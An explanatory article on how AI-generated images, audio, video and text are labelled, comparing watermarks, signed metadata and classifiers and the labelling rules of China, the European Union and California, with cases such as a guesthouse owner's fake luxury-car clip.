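# When synthetic media must be labelled, and who decides what misleads

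## What labels say and when they are required

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or materially altered. China has required labels on such material since September 2025, similar duties have applied in the European Union since August 2026, and the large social platforms have their own rules. Some of these rules apply to material because AI made it, while others apply only if it could deceive someone.

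In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in the north-western Chinese city of Lanzhou, posted a short AI-made video celebrating his "new Maybach", a luxury car he did not own. His actual vehicle is a van worth less than a tenth as much. Nothing on the screen showed that the clip was AI-made, and people congratulated him, while old friends called to ask for loans. China's labelling rules took effect a few weeks later. Wang told Xinhua, the state news agency, that if he had waited a month "people wouldn't have believed it" (*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks*, 2026). He is probably right, although a label would have shown only that the clip was AI-made, and his friends would have had to draw their own conclusion about the car.

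### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without tools, such as a caption on a video or a spoken disclaimer before a recording. Chinese law calls it an explicit label, which Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes as text, sound or graphics that users can clearly perceive. A machine-readable mark, called an implicit label in China, is metadata or a hidden watermark that software can read. Only a visible label would have helped Wang's friends as they scrolled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act but are not binding, state that a company required to disclose something to viewers cannot rely on a hidden mark to do so.

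Platform software can read a hidden mark and add a visible label, and investigators can use the mark to find the tool that made a file. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that in a cross-border case the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case.

Signed metadata, one of the three main labelling techniques, is a record attached to the file. The AI company records that AI made the content, then adds a time stamp and a cryptographic signature so that later tampering can be detected. Software can use the signature to verify where a statement about the file came from. The signature does not establish that the scene in the file is real, as LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) point out in *Unspectacular Feed*, and a screenshot creates a new image without the record.

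A watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels or a recording's sound that people do not notice but matching software can detect. Google's SynthID is one example. Because the pattern is part of the content, removing the metadata does not remove it, but editing can damage it until the software can no longer detect it.

A classifier is a model that looks for statistical traces of AI generation and estimates how likely it is that AI made the content. It is the only one of these techniques that works on material whose maker never marked it. However, it returns only a probability, and it can miss the output of generators that appeared after its training.

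None of these methods is reliable alone. The EU's Code of Practice for AI companies acknowledges this and in most cases calls for signatories to use at least two, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). It calls for signed metadata wherever the file format supports it, and an invisible watermark on everything except very short text. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that media is not synthetic.

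### Process labels and harm labels

A visible label can be a process label, such as "AI-generated", which describes how the content was made, or a harm label, which warns that the content may mislead, however it was made. In the policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction, calling harm labels "impact-based", and argue that designers of a labelling scheme must first choose its goal. If the goal is to tell people how content was made, the label should be neutral and will apply to a lot of harmless material, so platforms have no reason to show that material to fewer people. A scheme meant to prevent deception needs a stronger warning on fewer posts, and perhaps a lower ranking for those posts too.

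The brief also explains why a platform might prefer process labels even when its main concern is deception. Establishing what is true is hard and contentious, whereas a platform can often estimate how a file was made. Where the public is split over fact-checkers, people may also accept a statement about how the file was made more readily than a verdict on whether it is true.

The wording of a label affects what people understand. Members of the same team asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China how well nine terms fitted twenty types of content. Respondents associated "AI-generated" with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. But they said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. In later experiments by Wittenberg,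 Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, even a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post.

### Universal marking and harm-conditional rules

What a label says need not match its trigger, the legal or platform test that content must meet before a label becomes compulsory. The trigger in the AI Act's rule on deep fakes is based on deception. The rule covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing subjects and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. But the label it requires is a process label, which discloses that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. A viewer who sees this label cannot tell whether the law required it because the clip could fool people or whether a cautious advertiser added it to a harmless one.

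Universal marking rules apply to content because AI made it, whatever its effect on viewers. The clearest European example is the duty on AI companies to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to adapt, according to ANI's *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026). The duty exempts standard editing that leaves the original substantially unchanged. A universal rule is attractive because nobody has to judge the content, so software can do the labelling at enormous scale. Xinhua reported that in the four months after China's rules began, the country's main AI generation services, including DeepSeek and Doubao, labelled more than 150 billion items.

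A harm-conditional rule requires a label only when content could deceive or confuse, so someone has to decide which content could. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced such a rule on 2 December 2026. Realistic AI images, video and audio must carry a label, and Meta will limit the reach of posts that lack one. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images are exempt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. YouTube similarly puts a prominent label on photorealistic or meaningfully altered AI video, and discloses animated or slightly altered material in the expanded description.

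These rules nearly always test whether content could deceive people, so "harm" is a loose name for their standard. Nobody has to show that a viewer lost money or that a riot followed. Meta uses realism as a proxy for the potential to deceive. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the test is whether content can mislead the people likely to see it. The maker's intention is irrelevant, so a clip like Wang's could qualify even if he meant it as a joke. This standard is practical because a label has to be in place when the content is published, before there is any damage to prove.

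The same choice leaves out harms that do not depend on deception. Wittenberg and colleagues list non-consensual sexual imagery among the harms of generative AI in their 2023 brief. Labelling such an image "AI-generated" would correct a viewer's false belief but would not help the person depicted.

### Misled about origin, misled about the world

Deception also takes two forms. People can be misled about origin, when they take a generated clip for a recording, or about the world, when they come to believe something false, such as that a town has flooded or a friend has become rich. The Commission's guidelines draw a similar distinction between "authenticity", which concerns the source of content and how it came about, and "truthfulness", which concerns the facts. The two distinctions match only roughly, because the guidelines' "authenticity" also covers whether an event unfolded as shown,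 which is a question about the world.

The two mistakes can occur together or apart, and an AI label addresses only the mistake about origin.

| | Viewer believes something false about the world | Viewer believes nothing false about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer takes AI content for a recording | A realistic clip of a flood that never happened. The label corrects the mistake about origin; the viewer still has to infer that there was no flood. | A generated clip that illustrates a real flood. The label corrects the mistake about origin and may lead the viewer to doubt the flood. |
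| Viewer is right about origin | A genuine photograph with a false caption. An AI label does not apply, and the false belief stands. | An AI cartoon that everyone recognises as one. The label changes nothing. |

Wang's friends belong in the top left cell. The clip was their only evidence that Wang owned a Maybach, so a label would have removed their reason to believe it. But a label isn't evidence that the claim is false, because a man who owns a Maybach can also post an AI clip of one.

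The top right cell is easy to overlook. LeeYouk and Karahalios borrow journalism's distinction between documentary evidence and illustration to argue that a generated picture can help people imagine an event nobody filmed, provided they do not mistake it for a record. Here the label itself can do harm by lowering belief in a true report. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* examines this side effect.

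David Rand, who co-wrote the 2023 brief, told MIT Sloan that "a lot of misleading content is not AI-generated". A political image may be staged, conventionally edited or taken out of context, as Sekwenz (2026) notes in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, and AI labels will not apply to it. China has partly filled this gap. Its internet regulator has ordered platforms to make everyone who uploads a short video choose a label from a compulsory list, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The list covers fictional elements as well as AI material, so the order can apply to a staged scene shot on a phone.

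### Who could apply the label

Four parties are in a position to label content, and each knows something that the others do not.

The provider, the company that develops an AI system or offers it under its own name, can mark every output automatically as the system generates it, but does not know what caption the output will later appear with.

The uploader does know the caption and the purpose. EU law places the labelling duty on a narrower group, deployers, meaning people or bodies that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional activity. Under the Commission's guidelines, a private individual who posts deep fakes on social media does not have this duty. Wang would therefore not have had to label his clip under EU law if he posted it as a private person, though the company behind the AI tool would still have had to mark the file. He might have had to label the clip if he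 had used it to advertise his guesthouse. Chinese rules require users who publish AI content to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function, according to Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*. Relying on uploaders is a weak safeguard because the people who mean to deceive are the least likely to declare AI content, as Wittenberg and colleagues noted in 2023.

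Viewers can be misled even when a creator labels a synthetic clip. In February 2026, a clip of a silver car bursting into flames beside a ring of firecrackers drew thousands of likes and shares on X and Instagram. Annie Lab's fact-check *False* (2026) established that the clip's creator had labelled it as synthetic on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. That label informed viewers on Douyin but did not help those elsewhere who took the fire for a real one.

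That leaves much of the practical burden with the platform, which can see each post in context and run classifiers on all of them. Since May 2026, YouTube has applied a label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not specified whether AI was involved. Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, but the EU's separate law on online platforms places duties on the largest platforms.

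The fourth party, an authority, rarely labels individual posts. It sets the rules on when a label is required and punishes those who ignore them. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that China's regulators penalised three platforms. Sekwenz counts users as another party, because EU law also expects the largest platforms to let them flag suspected fakes. She doubts that users can recognise AI content reliably and warns that some will flag posts maliciously.

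### Five test items

Rules that sound alike give different results when applied to particular cases. Five items are enough to show what a given labelling trigger covers and what it doesn't.

1. An AI cartoon. Nobody takes it for a recording, and it makes no claim about the world. Universal marking covers it, while a harm-conditional rule should leave it alone. Meta gives almost this case, a landscape video in a cartoon style, as an example of content that needs no label.

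2. Real landscape footage with AI-made clouds. A filmmaker shoots an actual valley under a dull sky and has AI replace the sky. The item tests how much AI is enough, and the answer may depend on use: the clouds are decoration in a music video and something close to false evidence in a weather report. The Commission's guidelines lean the same way, treating a purely aesthetic change of background as minor and a substantial change to a news image as potentially misleading.

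3. A realistic clip of an invented flood. It misleads about origin and about the world at once, and both kinds of rule should catch it. Real cases are close at hand. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Harm to Businesses and Disaster Response in China* (2026) records synthetic disaster content that disrupted emergency response. In the city of Datong, China Daily reported, an employee used AI to fabricate text and video about a workshop explosion that had badly burned a worker. The company had had no accident at all.

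4. An influencer's authorised clone selling skincare. An authorised clone is an AI replica of a real person's face or voice, made with that person's consent. The influencer has agreed to everything, so nobody has stolen her likeness. Viewers may still think that she stood in front of a camera, and may go on to believe that she has used the cream. Her consent settles matters between her and the company that made the clone, and the viewers were never party to it.

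5. A genuine photograph with a false caption. Someone posts a real picture of an old flood and writes that it happened this morning. The picture may do as much damage as the invented clip, but AI had no part in it, so a rule about AI output has nothing to attach to, whether universal or harm-conditional. A process label would have to describe the picture, correctly, as a photograph. Only a harm label, or a fact-check, touches what is wrong with the post.

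## Marking everything that AI makes

People usually add false captions after a picture has left the tool that made it. Under universal marking, the provider doesn't have to guess what users will do with its output. It knows for certain that its own system made the picture, and its software can add the mark during generation.

That certainty is the main argument for the approach. Viewers also don't notice a hidden watermark, whereas a visible notice on an obvious cartoon is clutter. If a generated picture later turns up in a misleading post, the mark gives the platform stronger evidence that it is AI-made than a classifier would. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the largest platforms can use marks to find and label AI content, and so meet their separate EU duty to limit disinformation.

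### One image from prompt to platform

Suppose a user makes the invented flood with a commercial generator whose provider has signed the EU's voluntary code for AI companies, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues. The system adds a watermark as it produces the picture, though some providers add it just afterwards, which the Code also allows. The provider's software then attaches the metadata record and signs it with a private key. Under the industry standard C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), the signature also covers a cryptographic fingerprint of the image, so a record copied to a different image will fail the check.

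The user posts the file directly. The platform's software reads the record, checks the signature and identifies the company whose system made the image, without anyone having to decide whether the flood is believable.

If someone else posts a screenshot, the new file has no record. The platform can still look for the watermark, but each detector recognises only one kind, so the platform has to run the right one. A match may also lead back to the lost record. TechInformed describes a C2PA scheme that keeps a copy of the record elsewhere and uses the watermark, or a fingerprint of the image, to find it. If nothing matches, the platform has to rely on the uploader's word and a classifier. Platforms differ greatly in what they do with the marks they find.

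### Three designs

China puts the duty in the file's metadata. The national standard GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025, sets out five pieces of information:

- whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-made
- the name or code of the service that generated it
- a number that this service assigns to the content
- the name or code of the platform that distributes it
- a number that the platform assigns

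The generation service fills in the first three, and the platform adds its own details on upload. If the platform finds no record, it enters "may be" when the uploader declares AI use and "suspected" when it has only other traces of generation. The file therefore records who made it and who spread it. The standard makes cryptographic protection of this record optional, and China's labelling rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. The record is therefore easier to lose or alter than a signed one, and the rules rely on a ban on deleting, forging or hiding marks.

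Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their output and to give people a means of detecting the mark. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that does only one of these does not comply. The Act also sets four quality requirements for marking and detection taken together. *Effective* means that they find the provider's marks and let people distinguish its AI content from other material. *Reliable* means that they are accurate in normal conditions, and *robust* means that they are accurate after common edits or deliberate attacks. *Interoperable* means that detection works across companies, whichever technique each one uses.

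A provider has to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. No technical solution yet meets all four, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body. Signed metadata follows a shared standard (IPTC concludes that only C2PA fits the Code's description) but is easy to lose, while watermarks last longer but differ from provider to provider. The Code therefore usually requires signatories to use both, though a signatory may later switch to a single technique if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

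Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone, on passages longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Text watermarks are less reliable than image watermarks, and a provider may restrict their detectors to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. Otherwise, the detection tool must be free and open to anyone likely to see the content. If the tool is costly to run, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users, but never regulators, journalists or researchers.

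California began with a narrower law. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024), in the state's Business and Professions Code, applied to generative systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers had to offer users the option of a visible label, which the law terms a "manifest" disclosure. They also had to include a machine-readable mark, or "latent" disclosure, whether users wanted it or not. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

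The original design lasted less than two months. SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026, removed both the size threshold and the duty to offer a visible disclosure. The bill text published by CalMatters (2026) includes a finding that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, which may explain why the visible disclosure was dropped. The hidden disclosure must now contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". California's rules cover images, video and audio, but not text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that services offering only their own films or television programmes have also lost their exemption, which now covers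 only video games.

AB 853 also extends the law beyond AI companies. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data in widely adopted formats and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly remove that data. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the disclosure. The EU's AI Act places no equivalent duty on platforms, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks.

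| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
| Technique | Metadata; watermark encouraged | Signed metadata and watermark, for the Code's signatories in most cases | Any hidden disclosure that follows industry standards and is very hard to remove |
| Identifies | Generating service and platform | That AI made or altered the content; company and system encouraged | Provider, system, version, time |
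| Size threshold for providers | None | None | None since 30 September 2026; previously over one million monthly users |
| Who checks | Platforms, on upload | Anyone, with the provider's free tool | Anyone, with a free tool; large platforms from 2027 |

The chairs of the group that wrote the Code's provider rules called the EU and Californian rules "aligned" in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The rules do align on the hidden mark and the free checking tool, but a company that marks only its images could satisfy California while breaching EU law by leaving its chatbot's text unmarked. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. The EU's maximum penalty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever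 is lower for small companies.

### What providers had done by December 2026

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that providers of older systems have risked the same fines as everyone else since the EU's grace period ended on 2 December 2026.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the provider section of the Code, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Midjourney, which also makes image generators, and xAI, which develops Grok, were not on the list. A company can comply without signing, but it then has to show the authorities how. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's, and warn that they may face more requests for information.

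Some providers have gone further than a signature. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text generated by its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

This is good evidence of what companies intend, but weak evidence of how much synthetic media still carries a working mark when people see it. Xinhua's count of labelled items in China has the same limit, since it includes any labels that were lost when the items were shared. Detection was also unfinished at the deadline. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together, for example through a public signpost in the content that directs software to the right detector. IPTC wrote in June that fact-checkers had to upload an image to each provider's system in turn.

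### Where judgement comes back

The AI Act exempts tools from marking to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. To apply these exceptions, someone has to decide how much an edit changes the meaning.

The Commission's guidelines describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond that when it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. The test for substantial alteration is similar and depends on the case. The guidelines' examples show where the Commission draws the line:

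| | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spellchecking, light polishing, translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Photographs | Minor cropping and colour correction, removing red-eye, blurring faces, colourising a black-and-white picture | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes; altering someone's body shape or skin colour |
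| Sound | Removing noise; a custom voice that helps a disabled person to communicate | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| Video | Rescaling, limited stabilisation, automatic transitions | Realistic footage of events that did not occur |

Several of these examples don't fit easily with the idea that AI-made material gets a mark because AI made it. Software invents the colours when it colourises an old photograph, and it chooses every word of a machine translation. The two voice examples may involve much the same technique but differ in who is speaking and why, which the software can't detect from the recording. A provider also can't decide once for a whole product, because if a tool can do both minor retouching and full generation, the duty covers only some of its outputs.

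The valley with AI-made clouds falls in the gap. Replacing an object in a video requires a mark if it changes the meaning, and whether new clouds do so may depend on how someone later uses the clip, which the provider's software can't detect from the edit. A cautious provider could mark every edited file, since the exception does not forbid marking, but the filmmaker's footage of a real valley might then reach a platform with a signal that AI made it. A more detailed mark would help. The Code encourages providers to record the type of operation, such as object removal, and California's "created or altered" field makes a cruder distinction.

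California lists the minor modifications that need no mark, so nobody has to judge whether one of them changes the meaning. They are sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, removing noise, and changing brightness, contrast or colour. Replacing the sky is not on the list, so the provider must mark the clip. This rule is easy to program, but it also covers some trivial edits that the EU exempts, such as using a generative tool to steady a shaky video or fill in the edges of a picture to fit a wider frame.

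The guidelines remove other material from the EU duty because people never see it or because the risk of deception is small. Source code, single words and messages between machines need no mark. Nor does intermediate work on a film or game, although the finished AI content does. Three further concessions are narrow:

- Strictly technical output for industrial or business use needs no mark if it is meant only for a limited group of professionals inside the organisations concerned, and if safeguards prevent foreseeable misuse outside.
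- Live content in a video game or virtual-reality session may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records or shares the content, and people know that AI is producing it.
- A system built into a physical product, such as a car's navigation, may use metadata alone if the product technically prevents the output from leaving.

Each concession assumes that the output will stay where it is. That is reasonable for an engineering drawing on a company server, but less so for games, because players routinely record and post their sessions.

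### Lost marks and tools that add none

Ordinary sharing can strip a file's metadata, and people who intend to deceive can remove marks deliberately. A second layer of marking is one response, and the rules also try to prevent avoidable losses. The Code's signatories commit to preserving the metadata marks on files that users feed into their systems, and to not offering tools designed to defeat marks. California's ban on knowing removal by platforms should help more, because platforms are where many people see the file. These are sensible measures against removal by accident or for convenience, but I expect them to do much less against a determined forger.

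Tools that never add a mark are a harder problem. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model on their own computer, with no company involved when it generates content. Even a provider that wants to mark this content has difficulty, because a private signing key stored on a user's machine is no longer secret. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on key security for local use. It also encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself, so that companies using the model get the watermark with it.

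California approaches the problem through licensing and distribution. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the licensed system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to withdraw permission or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. But the provider has no duty to look for such changes, and the hosting rule likewise applies only to knowing conduct. Universal marking therefore covers only companies that regulators can reach. Those include most of the popular services, so marking probably covers a good deal of careless deception, such as a joke clip that spreads beyond its first audience.

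### Privacy and false trust

A mark that identifies content as AI-generated can also help identify the person who made it. China's content number and California's unique identifier attach to the file, but a provider that logs which account made each file can use them to trace the user. This helps people investigate fraud, but it also gives anyone who makes satirical images of officials a reason to avoid the tool.

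The EU gives the clearest answer to this objection. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for that purpose. The Code adds that detection tools must delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it. California's checking tool may reveal personal information found in a file only if the person concerned expressly agrees, after being warned that the information cannot be retracted from copies already circulating. This limit covers the tool's results but not the provider's own records of who generated what.

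Another objection is that marks may lend false credibility to whatever lacks them. In the EU, plenty of synthetic media will lawfully be unmarked, because the duty does not cover output from before 2 August 2026, and older systems had four more months to comply. Most people scrolling past a post will not notice that a hidden mark is missing, so the danger is greatest when someone checks and takes "no mark found" to mean "real". A provider's tool looks only for signs of that provider's own system. California renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is an improvement because the new name describes what the tool can do.

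The opposite complaint is that hidden marks do nothing for ordinary viewers. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and notes that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The AI Act requires clear information at the latest on first exposure. The guidelines take that to mean the moment when a person decides to verify a file and opens the detection tool, which is a strained reading. Ball's criticism seems right for private messages, where there may be no platform to add a visible label. On a public platform, the mark can still help viewers if the platform acts on it.

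One remedy for false trust is to mark genuine recordings as well. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in California must by default embed a hidden record of the device and the time of capture, as far as technically feasible. A viewer who checks such a photograph would then have direct evidence that a camera took it, and wouldn't have to infer this from the absence of an AI mark. Older devices will still produce genuine pictures without this record.

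## China: visible labels where the public could be confused

Chinese law requires a hidden mark on all AI-generated content, but it requires providers to add a visible label only where the public could be confused. Even Chinese state media tend to leave out this condition. Shortly before the current rules took effect, a state television programme, Huanqiu's *9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识*, reported that all AI-generated content would have to carry a label.

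The programme investigated livestream hosts on the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou who sold chilli seeds with footage of plants covered in huge, evenly spaced peppers. Most hosts assured the reporter that buyers would get what they saw. One clip showed a farmer picking peppers in nearly knee-deep water, and a security expert concluded that AI had very probably made the footage. Clips like these need a label under almost any test. The condition that the public could be confused matters more for cartoons, songs and retouched landscapes, where the need for a label depends on which part of the rules applies.

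### From unreal content to public confusion

China first required labels on AI-made media in 2019, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the internet regulator, issued *网络音视频信息服务管理规定*, rules on online audio and video, with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Article 11 requires a conspicuous label on "non-authentic" clips that services or their users make or spread with deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. A platform that finds such a clip without a label must stop distributing it until it has one. The article does not mention confusion, and the rules do not define "non-authentic", which China Justice Observer translates as "unreal". It is therefore unclear whether an animated dragon, which is unreal but not a fake recording of anything, needs a label.

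The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, introduced a different test and extended the duty to text, images and virtual scenes. "Deep synthesis" is the regulator's term for generating or editing content with deep learning and similar techniques. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their services produce, in a way that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label for certain services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public", in the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The translation in CYRILLA, another collection of legal texts, reads "confusion or misrecognition among the public". That is closer to the Chinese in 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), where the second verb, 误认, means mistaking one thing for another.

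As with other harm-conditional rules, a possible mistake is enough to require a label. The text does not specify whether the mistake must be about how the content was made or about the events it shows. But the label must alert the public to the deep synthesis, which suggests the drafters were mainly concerned with how the content was made.

Article 17(1) lists five types of service:

- text services that simulate a real person, such as chatbots and writing assistants
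- speech synthesis, voice imitation, and editing that significantly changes the features that identify a person
- images and video of people, including face generation, face swapping and the control of faces or poses
- realistic immersive scenes
- other services that generate or significantly alter content

A provider of any other deep synthesis service only has to offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it.

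### The label itself

The CAC and three other agencies issued the Labelling Measures in March 2025, and the Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 4 of AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) keeps the condition from the earlier Provisions, so a provider must add a visible label where its service falls within Article 17(1) of those Provisions. If users can download or copy the output, the file must carry the label too.

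The mandatory national standard that prescribes the metadata fields, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), also specifies the visible label. On an image, the label must sit at an edge or in a corner, with lettering at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side is long. On a video, it must appear in the opening picture for at least two seconds. The wording must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, so it is a process label, although it is required where content could confuse the public.

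Text and audio may carry less obtrusive labels than images and video. A small "AI" in the corner is enough for text, and a recording may carry the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, wrote that full labels disturb readers and listeners more than they disturb viewers, and that the corner mark borrows from the "TM" sign on trademarks. His article appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Most readers can guess what "AI" beside a paragraph means, but listeners who haven't learned the rhythm won't know that the beeps are a label.

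### Each item or each type of service

A company that runs a picture generator needs to know whether the confusion condition applies to each picture or to the generator as a whole, but the rules do not make this clear.

Some of the wording suggests that the visible label requirement depends on the type of service. Article 17 lists services, and its lighter duty applies to other services rather than to other content. Article 4 of the Measures also starts from the service. *人工智能生成合成内容标识、传播、审核等如何发展* (2025), a summary of the Measures on the state broadcaster's website 央视网, ties the visible label to services that imitate human writing or conversation, and does not mention confusion or the other four types of service. A service-level test is also easier for providers to apply.

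If being on Article 17(1)'s list were enough to require a visible label, the condition about confusion would be redundant. The list's last entry covers any service that generates or significantly alters content, which includes nearly every AI generator, and only the confusion condition stops Article 17(1) from applying to all of them. An informative, non-binding annex to the national standard also suggests a narrower test. It adds text-to-image, music and text-to-video tools to the list, but describes the typical cases for a visible label as those within these services that may cause confusion or misidentification. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) likewise treats the condition as one about content, and notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing.

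A workable compromise would be for providers to judge each function, such as face swapping or photorealistic video, and label all of its output if it tends to produce content that people could mistake for the real thing. Neither the Provisions nor the Measures confirms this reading. Providers also have little reason to test the limits of the requirement, because leaving a convincing fake unlabelled is a bigger risk for them than labelling a cartoon unnecessarily.

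### What platforms must label

Whatever the provider decides, the confusion test drops out once someone posts the file. Article 6 of the Measures sorts posts into three grades according to the evidence that AI made them:

| Grade | Evidence | Notice beside the post |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The file's metadata contains a hidden mark | The content is AI-generated |
| Declared | The platform finds no hidden mark, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
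| Suspected | There is no hidden mark or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

Article 6 applies at all three grades whether or not the content could confuse the public, and so does Article 10, which requires uploaders to declare AI content. An obvious cartoon that left the generator without a visible label should therefore get one when it reaches a platform, as long as the hidden mark survives or the uploader declares it as AI-made. For public posts, the claim that China labels everything is close to true, at least as the rules are written.

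The grades have some odd effects. If an uploader admits to using AI, the label says only that the clip "may be" AI-generated, although the uploader is the person most likely to know. A clip that has lost its metadata but still has "AI-generated" printed in its corner counts only as suspected. This caution is defensible, because anyone can make a false declaration or paste a label onto genuine footage.

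It is less clear how hard platforms must look for AI content. OCPL describes detection as a duty. Yu, whose bureau helped to build the system, wrote that it does not oblige platforms to detect AI content, because smaller ones may lack the technical capacity. On his account, the system relies on declarations and any traces platforms identify, and platforms must label what they notice. Yet the 2019 rules require audio and video platforms to use technology that identifies non-authentic clips. OCPL notes that those rules still apply where the Measures do not fully cover audio and video, so a video platform would be taking a risk if it relied on Yu's article alone.

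### Files without a visible label

Article 9 lets a user ask for output without a visible label, which designers and film editors often need. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The user does not have to give a reason or show that the content is harmless, so the unlabelled file could be a logo or a realistic picture of a flood.

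The hidden mark has to stay in the file's metadata, so a platform should still recognise the picture and put a notice beside the post. Under Article 9, the visible label therefore moves from the picture to the page around it, which works only as long as the metadata survives.

ByteDance, which owns Douyin, has applied the exemption in several ways, according to OCPL. Dramart, its service for making short AI videos, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the unmarked option. Its image and video generator Dreamina watermarks files for free users but not for paying subscribers. Seedance 2.0, a video generator for customers abroad, falls outside the Chinese rules and adds no watermark by default, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

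The Measures neither require nor forbid charging for files without the visible label. But a company that sells them has a commercial interest in users disliking the label, and the people most willing to pay may include those with something to hide. *Dual-Track Labeling Regulation and Institutional Refinement for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by 张 and 李 of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, proposes examining the substance of each request to prevent abuse. That would bring back case-by-case judgement, which Article 9 currently avoids.

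### Staged videos

In 2026 the CAC added a rule for short videos based on whether they show something that really happened. It began with a pilot. By March, six platforms had removed more than 37,000 misleading or staged videos, penalised over 3,400 accounts and labelled about 600,000 older videos, according to Yang's *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (2026). In May the CAC extended the scheme to all platforms after trials at 12 companies, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026).

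Nobody should now be able to publish a short video in China without first choosing a category. Xinhua listed five:

- fictional or dramatised content
- AI-generated content
- marketing information
- reposted content
- personal opinions

Uploaders who have filmed real events may instead choose "no label required", which viewers do not see. This is probably the sixth of the six compulsory options the CAC announced. Platforms had until the end of May to build the feature. 中国日报网's *每日一词* (2026) explained that platforms must also check new uploads and, in batches, older videos, correcting labels and warning uploaders. The CAC scheduled a crackdown on unlabelled videos to run until December.

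The "fictional" category also applies to scenes staged without AI, which the AI rules don't cover. Uploaders have to say whether a scene is acted, so the platform doesn't need to rule on whether a particular statement is true.

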